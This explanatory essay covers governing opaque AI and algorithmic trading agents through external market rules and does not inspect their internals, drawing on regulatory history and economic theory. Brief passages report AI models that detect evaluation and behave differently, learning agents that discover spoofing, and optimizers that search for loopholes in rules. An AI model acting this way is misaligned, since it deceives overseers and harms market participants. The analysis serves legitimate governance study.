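# Governing opaque optimizers through market rules instead of inspecting their internals

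## What is being governed, and what does the governor see?

External governance means steering an agent through rules, fees, limits and market design that apply to what it does. Inspection means examining the agent's code, model weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network) or reasoning to learn what it will do and why. Some people in the debate over artificial intelligence argue that external governance can provide much of the necessary control without inspection. An agent that pursues a goal responds to what its actions earn, so whoever sets the payoffs has some influence over it, even if nobody understands how it chooses. Markets are a natural place to test this argument. Stock exchanges have dealt for decades with trading programs that competing firms keep secret. Blockchains deal with anonymous software that competes over the order of transactions, and competition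 authorities deal with algorithms that set prices.

The governed agents are opaque optimizers, which pursue some goal effectively through a decision process that the governor (such as an exchange or a regulator) cannot read or predict in detail. A random number generator is also unpredictable, but it does not qualify because it has no goal, so a fee would not change its output.

*Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. It starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. For example, a trading program can be transparent to the engineer who wrote it but opaque to the exchange and to rivals.

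### Kinds of opacity

The simplest obstacle is an owner who knows how the system works but keeps it secret. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) describes a Wisconsin case in which the judge cited scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The developer regarded the algorithm as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could question how it had produced the scores. A court can end this kind of opacity by ordering disclosure. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over policies, training materials and other internal documents after years of dispute about its nH Predict algorithm, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*.

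Complexity is harder to address, because someone with access to the code can follow it and still fail to foresee what the system will do. Chesterman proposes calling in experts, which suits a large program that many people have extended over the years. It suits a market less well, because surprises there can come from interactions among many programs. *Move Fast and Break Things* (Chesterman, 2020) notes that US government investigators needed five months to explain the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour.

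Not even the owner of a system knows how it produces behaviour it has learned. The programmers of AlphaGo, the Google system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not explain how it arrived at its strategies, because training had adjusted the network until it won and no person had written the strategies down. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes not understanding why a trained network gives a particular output from not understanding how training produced that network. Designers can have full access to the learning process and still not understand it. The paper argues that this is because training resembles other complex systems in nature, where small differences at the start grow large, effects feed back on their causes, and the same part behaves differently in different surroundings.

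Müller instead classifies opacity by who does not know what the system does. Opacity is "shallow" when only the people affected do not know, "standard" when the analysts do not know either, and "deep" when the analysts could not possibly know. The difference between standard and deep opacity matters for inspection because better research tools can reduce standard opacity.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent AI models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, a complication that none of these schemes quite captures. When models do this, access to their weights and training logs does not settle how they will act in use. Rost compared six governance arrangements, from sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories, and found that disclosure helps with less capable systems but becomes less effective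 with highly capable ones. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis because the ratings are one analyst's and the most capable systems in the sample were also governed by some of the weakest institutions.

### Three traders

A hand-written trading program is at the readable end. One of its rules might be to buy a share in New York whenever a related contract rises in Chicago. Somebody chose each rule, and the owner can read every line, although the program is secret to outsiders and its effects become complex once it trades against thousands of others.

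A reinforcement-learning trader finds its own rules by trial and error. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes a common version, Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table with one number for every pair of a market state and an action. The number, Q, estimates the profit to expect from taking that action in that state. After each trade the program revises the entry. In the standard form of the method the revision is

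Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

where s is the state, a the action, r the profit just made, and α the weight on new experience. The last term is the best value the table holds for the next state, s′, which γ discounts because it lies in the future. If the table values "buy after a fall" at 10, the latest experience comes out at 20 and α is 0.1, the entry moves to 11. Most of the time the program picks the action with the highest number, and sometimes it tries another one to learn more.

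Anyone with access can read every number in such a table, but this is of limited help because the entries keep changing in response to other traders, some of whom may be learning too. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, which is hard to read even at a single moment. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026), a study of networks that learn to offset the risk of options, calls neural hedges hard to audit. It also points to a partial remedy, distillation, in which researchers fit a simpler, more readable policy to the network's behaviour.

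A language-model agent is the least readable of these systems. Its owner types an instruction in ordinary English, and a model trained by another company decides how to carry it out. The model's behaviour is learned, the company keeps the weights secret, and the owner usually hasn't seen the training either. Unlike a Q-table, the agent can give reasons in words, but those reasons may not match the process that produced the trade.

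These agents already trade, and for now the least readable of them work mostly for small investors. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US broker opened them to all of its roughly 29 million customers, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. More than 150,000 customers had by then opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version. By contrast, *AI in Trading* (FMSB, 2026), a February review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, found no fully autonomous AI in wholesale markets and no generative AI trading directly. *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders at large institutions still held that view in November, citing the risk of rogue agents among their reasons.

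### Where the agents act

Most share trading runs through an order book, an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell, which the exchange ranks by price and then by time of arrival. An offer to buy is a bid and an offer to sell is an ask. Suppose the book for one share holds five orders:

| Side | Price | Shares | Arrived | Who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | $10.03 | 400 | 9:30:02 | Pension fund |
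| Ask | $10.02 | 200 | 9:30:01 | Market maker |
| Bid | $9.98 | 200 | 9:30:01 | Market maker |
| Bid | $9.98 | 100 | 9:30:04 | Private investor |
| Bid | $9.97 | 500 | 9:30:03 | Mutual fund |

The best bid is $9.98 and the best ask is $10.02, so the spread is four cents. A market maker is a trader who offers both to buy and to sell, and profits from the spread. When someone wants to sell 100 shares immediately, the market maker buys them at $9.98, ahead of the private investor, whose bid at the same price came three seconds later. When someone else wants to buy 100 shares, the market maker sells them at $10.02. The market maker now holds no shares and has earned $4, which the two customers paid to avoid waiting.

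If good news then raises the share's value to $10.10, the market maker needs to cancel its offer to sell 100 shares at $10.02. If a faster trader buys them first, the market maker loses eight cents a share, or $8, which is the profit from two such round trips. Trading firms therefore spend heavily on speed, and contests to react first to the same signal are called latency races. Market makers also cancel and replace their orders constantly, so a cancelled order is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

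A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in step without a central operator. A user signs a transaction and sends it to a pool of pending transactions that anyone can read, unless the user has chosen a private route. At short intervals one participant publishes a block, which is an ordered batch of transactions, and the other computers check it and add it to the record. On Ethereum, a blockchain that hosts much automated trading and lending, a specialist called a builder usually assembles the block. Validators, who put down a deposit in order to check and publish blocks, take turns publishing, and the one whose turn it is is called the proposer. Users offer fees to get in sooner, but whoever assembles the block decides which transactions go in and in what order, and doesn't have to follow the order in which they arrived. One person's purchase raises the price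 for the next, so the order is worth money, and the profit from choosing it is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

### Governing from outside

A governor can influence a model's behaviour in such places without reading anyone's code, by changing the environment in which the model operates. *AI in Capital Markets*, published in April 2026 by the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, traces a model's behaviour to that environment, the goals people give the model, the limits they build into it and the data they train it on. The instruments of this external governance fall into six groups.

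- Entry conditions decide who may take part and on what terms. Under the EU directive's title *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its home country's regulator and the regulator of the trading venue, and must test its systems fully.
- Hard limits block an action whatever the agent's reasons for it. Examples are a maximum order size, a cap on the position a trader may hold, and a price collar, which rejects orders too far from the current price. With a 5% collar around $10.00, a program that bid $11 for the share in the example would get no trade.
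- Fees and taxes leave the action open and change what it pays. The UK's rulebook, in FCA's *MAR 5.3A Systems and controls for algorithmic trading*, lets venues charge more for an order that a trader cancels than for one that executes, and more again to participants who cancel a high share of their orders.
- Matching rules determine who trades with whom, and at what price. Ranking by time of arrival is such a rule, and it is the one that makes speed pay.
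- Halts stop or slow trading for everybody once prices move past a set limit.
- Penalties after the event include fines, bans and the cancellation of trades. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, summarising the EU rules, notes that venues must be able to cancel, vary or correct a transaction in exceptional cases.

Unlike the other rules, penalties need a person to pay them. The AFM holds that market participants remain responsible for their trading however opaque their models become. That principle is harder to sustain for retail agents. Robinhood (2026) places all risk from an agent's orders on the customer, who may understand no better than the broker why the agent placed them.

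Monitoring falls between external rules and inspection, and means watching what an agent does without reading its internals. An exchange can log every order and cancellation, and the UK rules make venues require a flag on orders that come from algorithms. FMSB favours monitoring. In its review, FMSB expects attempts to explain complex models to run into practical limits, and recommends watching outputs and keeping independent controls between the model and the market. This preference is unsurprising, because FMSB speaks for market participants, who would bear much of the cost of inspection. But the reasoning holds up in simple cases, since a firm that cannot say why a model forecast a certain price can still check the forecast against the price that followed.

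Monitoring works less well for conduct that looks innocent one order at a time. FMSB gives the hypothetical example of a learning agent that discovers it can get better prices by placing large orders on the other side of the book and quickly cancelling them. People who do this deliberately are spoofing, a form of market manipulation. A monitor has to know the pattern to catch it, and an agent that searches widely may find patterns that nobody has listed.

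External governance does not suit some decisions. Chesterman contrasts medicine with law. Regulators approve a drug whose mechanism is uncertain if trials show that it works, but a prison sentence draws part of its legitimacy from the reasons behind it, and a good average record would not have resolved Loomis's complaint. Trading is closer to the medical case. The buyer of a share has no claim to know why the seller sold, and the public mostly needs results from the market, such as fair prices and low trading costs.

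### Two tests for a rule

Results can also mislead, so the following sections examine whether each rule changed the behaviour it targeted and whether the harm fell or moved elsewhere.

If an exchange introduces a fee on cancelled orders, and cancellations fall by a third there but stay level for similar shares on exchanges without the fee, then the fee has changed behaviour. But a market maker who can no longer cancel cheaply runs a greater risk of selling at a stale price, and may cover that risk by widening the spread from four cents to six, which would make trading more expensive for investors. Or fast traders may move to a venue without the fee, in which case the exchange's own figures would improve while the market as a whole stayed the same.

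Answering either question requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule, and the data are often scarce. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms. Much of the work on learning traders therefore relies on simulation. Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because being in a laboratory does not in itself change how an algorithm behaves, as it can with a human volunteer. That removes one source of error, but the simulated market must still resemble the real one in its costs and mix of traders. A rule that works on three identical programs in a simulation may fail on an exchange with thousands of different ones.

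## Why might rules steer an agent nobody understands?

The argument for governing an opaque optimizer from outside assumes that the agent responds to payoffs, that the governor can observe the acts that matter, that it can attach consequences the agent cannot escape, and that its rules cover the acts that do harm. If all four assumptions hold, the governor can make harmful acts unprofitable, and an agent that pursues profit will avoid them, so the governor does not need to know the agent's internals.

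Suppose an exchange bans trading programs from pushing up a share's price in the last minute of the day, because funds use the closing price to value their holdings. The exchange fines offenders, but a fine changes a program's behaviour only if it lowers the quantity the program maximizes. If the owner of a Q-learning trader subtracts the fine from the profits that update its table, the program learns to avoid the trades that led to it. If the fine arrives two years later and the owner pays it from another account, the table doesn't change. The owner then has to retrain the program or switch it off for the rule to have any effect on its trading.

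The exchange also has to detect a violation and trace it to someone. A program that sends half its orders through a second broker, or trades a linked contract on another exchange, may leave an ordinary-looking record at each venue. Even if the exchange catches an offender, the offender may escape the consequences. A firm can go bankrupt or move abroad, and the anonymous owner of a blockchain account can abandon it.

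Gaps in the rule are the hardest of these problems to fix in advance. If the ban covers the last minute, a program can buy in the minute before. Nobody has to plan this, since a program that learns by trial and error will shift to the earlier minute if trades then are still profitable. A more capable optimizer responds more reliably to a fine, but it also searches more thoroughly for acts the rule doesn't cover.

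Hard limits require fewer assumptions than fines do. A price collar works whether or not the program responds to payoffs, so it would also stop a faulty program with no coherent goal. Fees and fines require the governor to know at least roughly what the agent is pursuing. A $1,000 fee might deter a program that earns $500 from moving the closing price, but not one whose owner holds a contract elsewhere that pays $1m if the price rises.

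### A rule that works without knowing bidders' minds

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions into outcomes and payments. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by acting as the designer intends. The standard example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The designer wants everyone to bid what the item is worth to them.

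Suppose a bidder values the item at $100. If the highest rival bid is $80, an honest bid of $100 wins the item for $80, and the bidder gains $20. A bid of $90 would gain the same $20, and a bid of $70 would lose the item and gain nothing. If the highest rival bid is $110, a bid of $100 loses and gains nothing, while a bid of $120 wins the item at a loss of $10. In general, a bidder with value v facing a highest rival bid of b earns v − b by winning and nothing by losing. An honest bid wins when v − b is positive and loses when it is negative, so no other bid can do better.

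The auctioneer doesn't have to know anyone's value, or what the bidders believe about each other. In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, bidders gain by bidding below their values, and how far below depends on what they expect rivals to bid. The second-price rule removes that guesswork for both people and programs. Bergemann, Koh and Morris have applied this kind of mechanism design to AI.

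The guarantee depends on bidders not colluding and the auctioneer not cheating. Suppose three bidders value the item at $100, $80 and $50. If the first two agree that the second will stay out, the winner pays $50 instead of $80. An auctioneer who reads the sealed bids can raise the price from $80 by inserting a fake bid of $99. Even when honest bidding is the best strategy, a badly trained program may still bid something else.

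### Traders that bid at random

A famous experiment went further and removed almost all of the traders' intelligence. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) traces it to a course on program trading that Shyam Sunder began teaching at Carnegie Mellon University after the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on such trading. Students first traded by hand in a computerized double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers can both post offers at any time. Each of the six sellers had a private cost for every unit, each of the six buyers had a private value, and nobody knew the overall supply and demand. Theory predicted prices of $82 to $86, where supply meets demand, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

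The students then wrote programs to trade in their place and asked Sunder to enter one too. Sunder and a colleague, Dhananjay Gode, wrote a strategy in a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The programs had no memory and learned nothing. Twelve copies captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade, almost the same share as the human traders. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the figure before publishing the result in 1993.

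*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) illustrates percentage efficiency with a small example. Five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs, which yields (10 + 8 + 6) − (1 + 3 + 5) = 15. If instead the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down the list, all five pairs trade without loss, but each pair gains only 1. The total gain is then 5 out of a possible 15, so the market is 33% efficient.

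The market's rules make the second outcome unlikely. Buyers with high values tend to make higher random bids, and the auction gives the highest bid priority, so they usually trade first. Sunder and Gode calculated each rule's contribution in a simple model with the worst possible mix of traders. Random allocation without prices can bring efficiency close to zero. Making bids binding and giving priority to the best price raises the minimum expected efficiency to 75%, and letting sellers post prices as well raises it to 81%. Sunder concludes that efficiency depends mainly on a market's rules.

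Critics have found that the result is narrower than it first seemed. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the random traders' average price can be far from the equilibrium price, by an amount that probability theory predicts. When they gave the traders a simple form of learning, the results came significantly closer to human data. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that the random traders' prices converge at all. In their simulations, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people. These objections concern prices and do not challenge the finding of high efficiency.

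A more serious objection to external governance concerns the ban on trading at a loss. When Gode and Sunder let traders bid above their values or sell below their costs, Tubaro notes, efficiency was low and prices swung wildly, so the ban was essential. Gode and Sunder described it as discipline that the market imposes, like a budget constraint. But Gjerstad and Shachat point out that a real exchange could not impose it, because the exchange would have to know each buyer's private value. An exchange can check that a buyer has $100 to spend, but not that the good is worth $100 to that buyer. The ban instead came from the traders' own code, which gave them a small amount of rationality.

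*Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes the assumption that traders can keep drawing new random offers, and finds that avoiding losses is then no longer enough for efficiency. The rules still make a difference in that setting, where the double auction does better than other sequential ways of arranging trades.

The random traders are also not opaque optimizers, because they pursue no goal beyond avoiding losses and never look for a weakness in the rules or in each other. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, used reinforcement learning to search for better strategies in markets of such simple traders, and found profitable ones. A market that works well with foolish traders may therefore still be open to exploitation by clever ones. The 1993 experiment supports the claim that a governor can get good results from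 a market without understanding its traders, but it provides little evidence about whether penalties will restrain a trader looking for a way around them.

### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker supplied the basic theory of penalties in an essay first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offence as a choice like any other, which a person makes if it promises more than the alternatives. Call the gain from the offence g, measured against the best lawful alternative, the probability of punishment p, and the fine F. An offender who escapes keeps g, and one who does not is left with g − F. The expected result is

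(1 − p) · g + p · (g − F) = g − pF

An offender who cares only about the average result is deterred when the expected fine, pF, is greater than the gain, g. A smaller fine can deter someone who dislikes risk, while someone who enjoys risk will need a larger one.

If a manipulation earns $10m and the authorities catch one case in five, the fine has to exceed $10m ÷ 0.2 = $50m to make the offence unprofitable on average. Confiscating the $10m gain counts towards this total, so the additional fine would have to exceed $40m. If the total penalty only equalled the profit, the offence would still have an expected gain of $8m.

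Suppose the firm has only $30m of capital. It cannot lose more than that, so the expected penalty is at most 0.2 × $30m = $6m, however large the fine. If the authorities can also seize the $10m gain, the expected penalty rises to only $8m. Fines alone cannot deter this firm unless the chance of detection rises above one in three, or one in four if the gain is still there to seize.

The same limit undercuts Becker's conclusion that the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormous sums. He reasoned that catching offenders is expensive, while fines can be raised at little cost. But a fine can't collect more from a thinly capitalized firm than the firm is worth, so the governor has to pay for better detection.

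*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) extended the point from deliberate offences to accidents. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. People who can't pay in full therefore take up too many risky activities and take too little care in them. For example, suppose a faulty trading program could cause $100m of losses, and $5m of extra testing would cut the chance of this from 10% to 2%. The testing is worth doing because it prevents $8m of expected losses. But a firm with $30m of capital would save only 8% of $30m, or $2.4m, so it will skip the tests.

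Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes firms liable only if they were careless. A firm with $60m of capital that must pay for every accident saves $4.8m by testing, slightly less than the testing costs. Under a negligence rule, testing frees the firm from liability and saves it 10% of $60m, or $6m, so it tests. However, a court can apply that rule only if it can judge whether the firm took care. For a trading program, this may mean examining how the firm built and tested it, which brings back some of the inspection that external rules were meant to replace.

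Insurance has a similar problem. If the person with $30,000 fully insured the $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses they would never have borne, so many such people will not buy full cover. Those who do may become less careful unless the insurer can observe their precautions. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) examines rules that require people to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance before they take part in an activity. Governments already impose such rules on drivers, banks and firms that transport hazardous waste. A governor can check a capital requirement without knowing how an opaque agent works, though the requirement also keeps out small firms that would have done no harm.

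### Law in place of shared values

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares nothing for ethical rules and obeys the law only to avoid paying damages or going to jail. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, applies this idea to companies that make robots. Philosophers had been debating which moral theory a self-driving car should follow in an unavoidable crash. Casey replies that a profit-maximizing company will design the car to minimize the company's legal liability, so the company will consider only the harms that the law makes it pay for.

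Casey imagines five teenagers chasing a ball into the road. The car must either hit them or swerve and overturn, injuring its one passenger. Where the company has to pay for every injury its cars cause, the car swerves, because paying one victim is cheaper than paying five. Where the law denies compensation to people whose own carelessness contributed to the accident, the company owes the teenagers nothing, and the car hits them. The moral situation is the same in both places. Casey concludes that citizens who dislike the result should change the law rather than lecture the engineers.

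The example supports the claim that liability can steer a machine's designer, but it also shows that the outcome depends entirely on the rule being right. Casey limits the argument to AI built for specific tasks and assumes that the company can make the car do what it chooses. If a system learns its behaviour, the company may have every reason to avoid liability and still fail to make the system behave in a way that avoids it.

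The economist Robin Hanson made a broader version of the argument in a 2009 blog post. He wrote that people should want robots that are capable and law-abiding, whereas experts at a workshop had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He compared the choice to picking a country to live in. A sensible migrant would look for prosperity, useful trading partners and protection from theft, and would pay little attention to surveys of what the inhabitants value. Once robots far surpass humans, he argued, what matters is that they respect human property rights, and he thought they would be more likely to do so if they used the same law to keep peace among themselves.

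In a follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson explained that strangers can live together without caring about each other because large societies have reduced war and theft mainly through ways to make commitments and monitor key acts. Hanson argued that worrying about robots' values distracts from practical measures, such as mixing robots and people so that alliances include both, and avoiding institutions that treat the two groups differently. Hanson did not claim that robots' values make no difference or that people have nothing to fear from robots.

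Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about AI risk, agreed with the conclusion but disputed part of the reasoning. She argued that an AI that wanted people to flourish would in principle be far better for them than one that only traded with them, but outsiders could not tell whether they had such an AI, because nobody can fully predict an agent more intelligent than themselves. When it does something surprising, they cannot tell whether it is serving their values in a clever way or pursuing something else. Checking whether it has followed a simple rule is much easier.

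Grace pointed to companies, which society controls mostly through laws because their values are so hard to judge. It is hard to establish whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, and virtually impossible to establish whether its policy on breaks was the best one according to some agreed set of values. An AI's programmer may be better able to judge its values, but everyone else would have to trust the programmer.

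Both arguments depend on how power is distributed. Grace accepted that if one AI quickly became able to control everything, its values would be what to focus on, because nobody could enforce a rule against it, but expected AI to improve in steps, with no single agent stronger than the rest of society for a long time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the same weakness in an objection about hard power. A stock exchange plainly has the power to enforce its rules, since it can disconnect any trader.

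### Does a good regulator need a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to have proved that regulating a system well requires modelling it. This seems to contradict the whole argument for governing opaque optimizers through rules. If that meant modelling the system's internals, nobody could regulate an opaque optimizer well from outside.

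In their set-up, the system produces an event s, the regulator responds with an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) · log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as outcomes become more scattered. The best regulator is the one that makes it as small as possible.

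Suppose the best regulator sometimes responds to the event s with an action that leads to outcome A, and sometimes with one that leads to outcome B. If A is at least as common as B overall, choosing the first action slightly more often would concentrate the outcomes and lower their entropy, so the regulator was not the best. Every action that a best regulator takes in response to s must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it could always use the same one without changing the entropy. So the simplest best regulator has a fixed response to each event.

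In the theorem, "model" means only this fixed mapping from events to responses. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 18°C qualifies, although it contains nothing about how the room loses heat. So does an exchange rule that stops trading whenever prices fall by 10%. Conant and Ashby relate their result to a "black box" comparison, which uses inputs and outputs but not internal states. Under the theorem, a model of behaviour can therefore be enough, and inspection is not required.

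Observing an agent's behavior is enough only if it lets the governor tell apart the situations that need different responses. If two trading programs have identical records but one will sell everything at once in a crash, no rule based on those records can treat them differently. The exchange can cap both programs' holdings, which limits the damage but also restricts the harmless program, or it can inspect their internals.

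When a rule takes effect also matters. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to causes from those that respond to errors, using a cow's temperature as an example. If the cow's blood cools, its brain makes the body produce more heat, but usually the skin senses cold air and the body reacts before the blood cools at all. Regulation that waits for the error can never be perfect, because some error has to happen first. Fines have this defect because they follow the harm, but a limit applied to each order before it reaches the market avoids it. Inspection could in principle catch a cause even earlier, before the program has sent any order.

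The theorem is a weak guide to governing markets for two reasons. First, low entropy means only that outcomes are predictable, so a market that crashed every day would score perfectly. Second, the proof assumes that the probabilities of the system's events are fixed or change slowly, but trading programs adapt to the rules. If an exchange sets a fee using last year's orders, the fee changes which orders arrive this year, so the exchange has to keep updating its model of the programs' behaviour even if it never reads their code.

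## Do trading regulators look inside the algorithms?

Regulators seldom read trading code, and usually only after something has gone wrong. In late 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The rule would have let the agency demand trading firms' source code without a subpoena. The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016, then withdrew it in July 2020 and instead told exchanges to control the risks of electronic trading.

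### What the CFTC wanted to read

The first version treated source code like any other business record that CFTC staff could ask to see. Trading firms objected strongly. The revised version, the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), required firms to keep their code, a history of changes to it, and chronological logs of what the system did for five years. "Code" included settings and any logic built into chips. The CFTC could obtain the records by subpoena when investigating a violation, or by a "special call" when overseeing the market, and its commissioners would have to approve either. Staff expected the rule to cover about 120 firms, each trading at least 20,000 contracts a day on average.

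The CFTC said that it wanted the code in order to understand events such as market disruptions, and that it did not seek routine access. It also would not have approved algorithms before firms used them, a point commissioner Christopher Giancarlo welcomed in his *Opening Statement* at a CFTC staff roundtable (2016).

CFTC chairman Timothy Massad argued for access to trading firms' code at the *Open Meeting of the Commission to Consider a Supplemental Proposal* (2016). Regulators had long reviewed the records of people who traded by hand, including confidential details of their strategies and inventories. Massad said firms should not escape the same scrutiny by using machines. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, added that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone.

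Several other commenters told the CFTC that its staff would not understand the code, or that code alone could not explain a trade. For instance, a line of code that sells when volatility passes a threshold explains little without the threshold and the volatility at that moment. The CFTC responded by also demanding log files, because they might show whether market data, a changed setting or a piece of code had triggered the trade.

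Many trading firms also had no code to hand over, because they used software from outside vendors. One vendor, TT, said it did not show its code to customers and the CFTC could understand how the technology worked without seeing the code. The revised plan still made the trading firm responsible for producing its vendor's code.

### Why the CFTC gave up

Giancarlo voted against the revision, pointing out in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) that the CFTC could already get source code with a subpoena. Staff confirmed at the open meeting that the enforcement division had done so several times, while the market surveillance staff never had. A special call would have been no faster, because it would also have needed a commissioners' vote. The code's owner could ask a judge to narrow or block a subpoena, but could not have done so with a special call.

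Giancarlo also doubted that the government could keep the code safe, citing the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency. He wanted the rule to say that staff would read code only on the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and would return it afterwards. The CFTC's plan allowed such precautions but did not guarantee them.

By 2020 the commission had new members, and it voted three to two to drop the plan. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) ruled out making firms divulge their code "absent a subpoena", which left the existing subpoena power in place. The CFTC therefore objected to taking code without giving the owner a chance to contest the demand. It did not conclude that code was uninformative or too sensitive for a regulator ever to hold. The majority also rejected the plan's requirement that more firms register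 and its detailed list of risk controls. The new chairman, Heath Tarbert, said the list would have frozen the controls as they stood in 2015.

The two dissenters, Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz, did not argue mainly for access to code. Berkovitz conceded that parts of the plan may have been "a bridge too far", but valued its attempt to place controls at several points on an order's way to the market. Behnam argued that the industry's dislike of a few ideas was no reason to discard the rest.

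The CFTC replaced Reg AT with three principles for exchanges, which the trade body FIA summarised in *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). An exchange must have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, must apply its own risk controls, and must tell the CFTC about disruptions. The commission adopted the principles by four votes to one on 8 December 2020, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Electronic Trading Rules* (2020). An exchange complies if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed" for the purpose. The CFTC (2020) gave exchanges 180 days from the effective date to comply.

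Behnam cast the dissenting vote. FIA's *CFTC finalizes electronic trading principles and bankruptcy reforms* reports that he called the rule a "victory lap" that wrote down what exchanges already did. His earlier dissent, printed with the CFTC's withdrawal notice, described a surge in the Eurodollar futures market in autumn 2019, when the volume of data from trading activity reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. Behnam thought that mandatory limits could have prevented the surge. Tarbert thought that exchanges knew their own systems best and needed freedom to adjust their controls. The episode partly supports both views, because the exchange acted without reading anybody's code, but only after the surge had begun.

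### The broker's checks

In US share trading, brokers apply the main controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* compares the rule with the CFTC's principles, which use similar "reasonably designed" language but apply to exchanges. When a trading firm sends an order through its broker, the broker's system must do the following before the order reaches the market.

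1. It checks the customer's credit limit and the broker's own capital limit. If the customer's limit is $10m and its existing positions and open orders already use $9.8m, the system blocks a new order for $500,000.
2. It checks the order's size and applies a price collar.
3. It looks for signs of duplicate orders, such as a program sending the same order hundreds of times in a second.
4. It checks legal requirements that apply before a trade, such as a ban on that customer trading a particular share.

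The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. Before the rule, some brokers let fast traders send orders to exchanges under the brokers' names without passing through their checks, a practice called naked access. Traders can no longer avoid the checks this way or replace the broker's limits with their own. The rule also covers trades a broker makes with its own money. Each year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

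Like other hard limits, these checks work only if someone chooses sensible limits and makes sure that the software enforces them.

### Tests, labels and black boxes

The EU's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, regulate more of what happens inside the trading firm. A firm must test its algorithms away from the live market. Before deploying an algorithm, the firm must cap the number of instruments it trades, the size of its orders and the positions it builds up. The firm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders at every venue. High-frequency traders must also keep time-ordered records of every order and cancellation.

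EU regulators can ask a trading firm to describe its strategies, limits and tests, and can request more information about its systems at any time. The EU therefore combines outside controls with some inspection, but regulators mostly see the firm's description of an algorithm and do not have to read the code. If the algorithm learns, that description may be a better guide to how the firm trained it than to what it will do next.

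Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 made trading records more informative by requiring traders on German exchanges to mark orders generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm. MiFID II later brought similar identifiers to the rest of the EU. Suppose one firm runs twenty programs, and one of them is spoofing. Orders from the other nineteen could hide the pattern in the firm's combined records. With labels, an investigator can pull out one program's orders and ask the firm about it, though the labels don't show why the program placed them.

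In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) divided the algorithms that brokers offer to small investors into two groups. The provider of a "white box" algorithm discloses its logic and the user could reproduce it, while the user of a "black box" algorithm does not know the logic and could not reproduce it. A black-box provider must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. Exchanges also give each algorithm an identifier that its orders must carry.

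SEBI postponed the start twice. From January 2026, it barred brokers that had missed interim deadlines from signing up new retail clients for this kind of trading, and it required every broker to comply by 1 April 2026.

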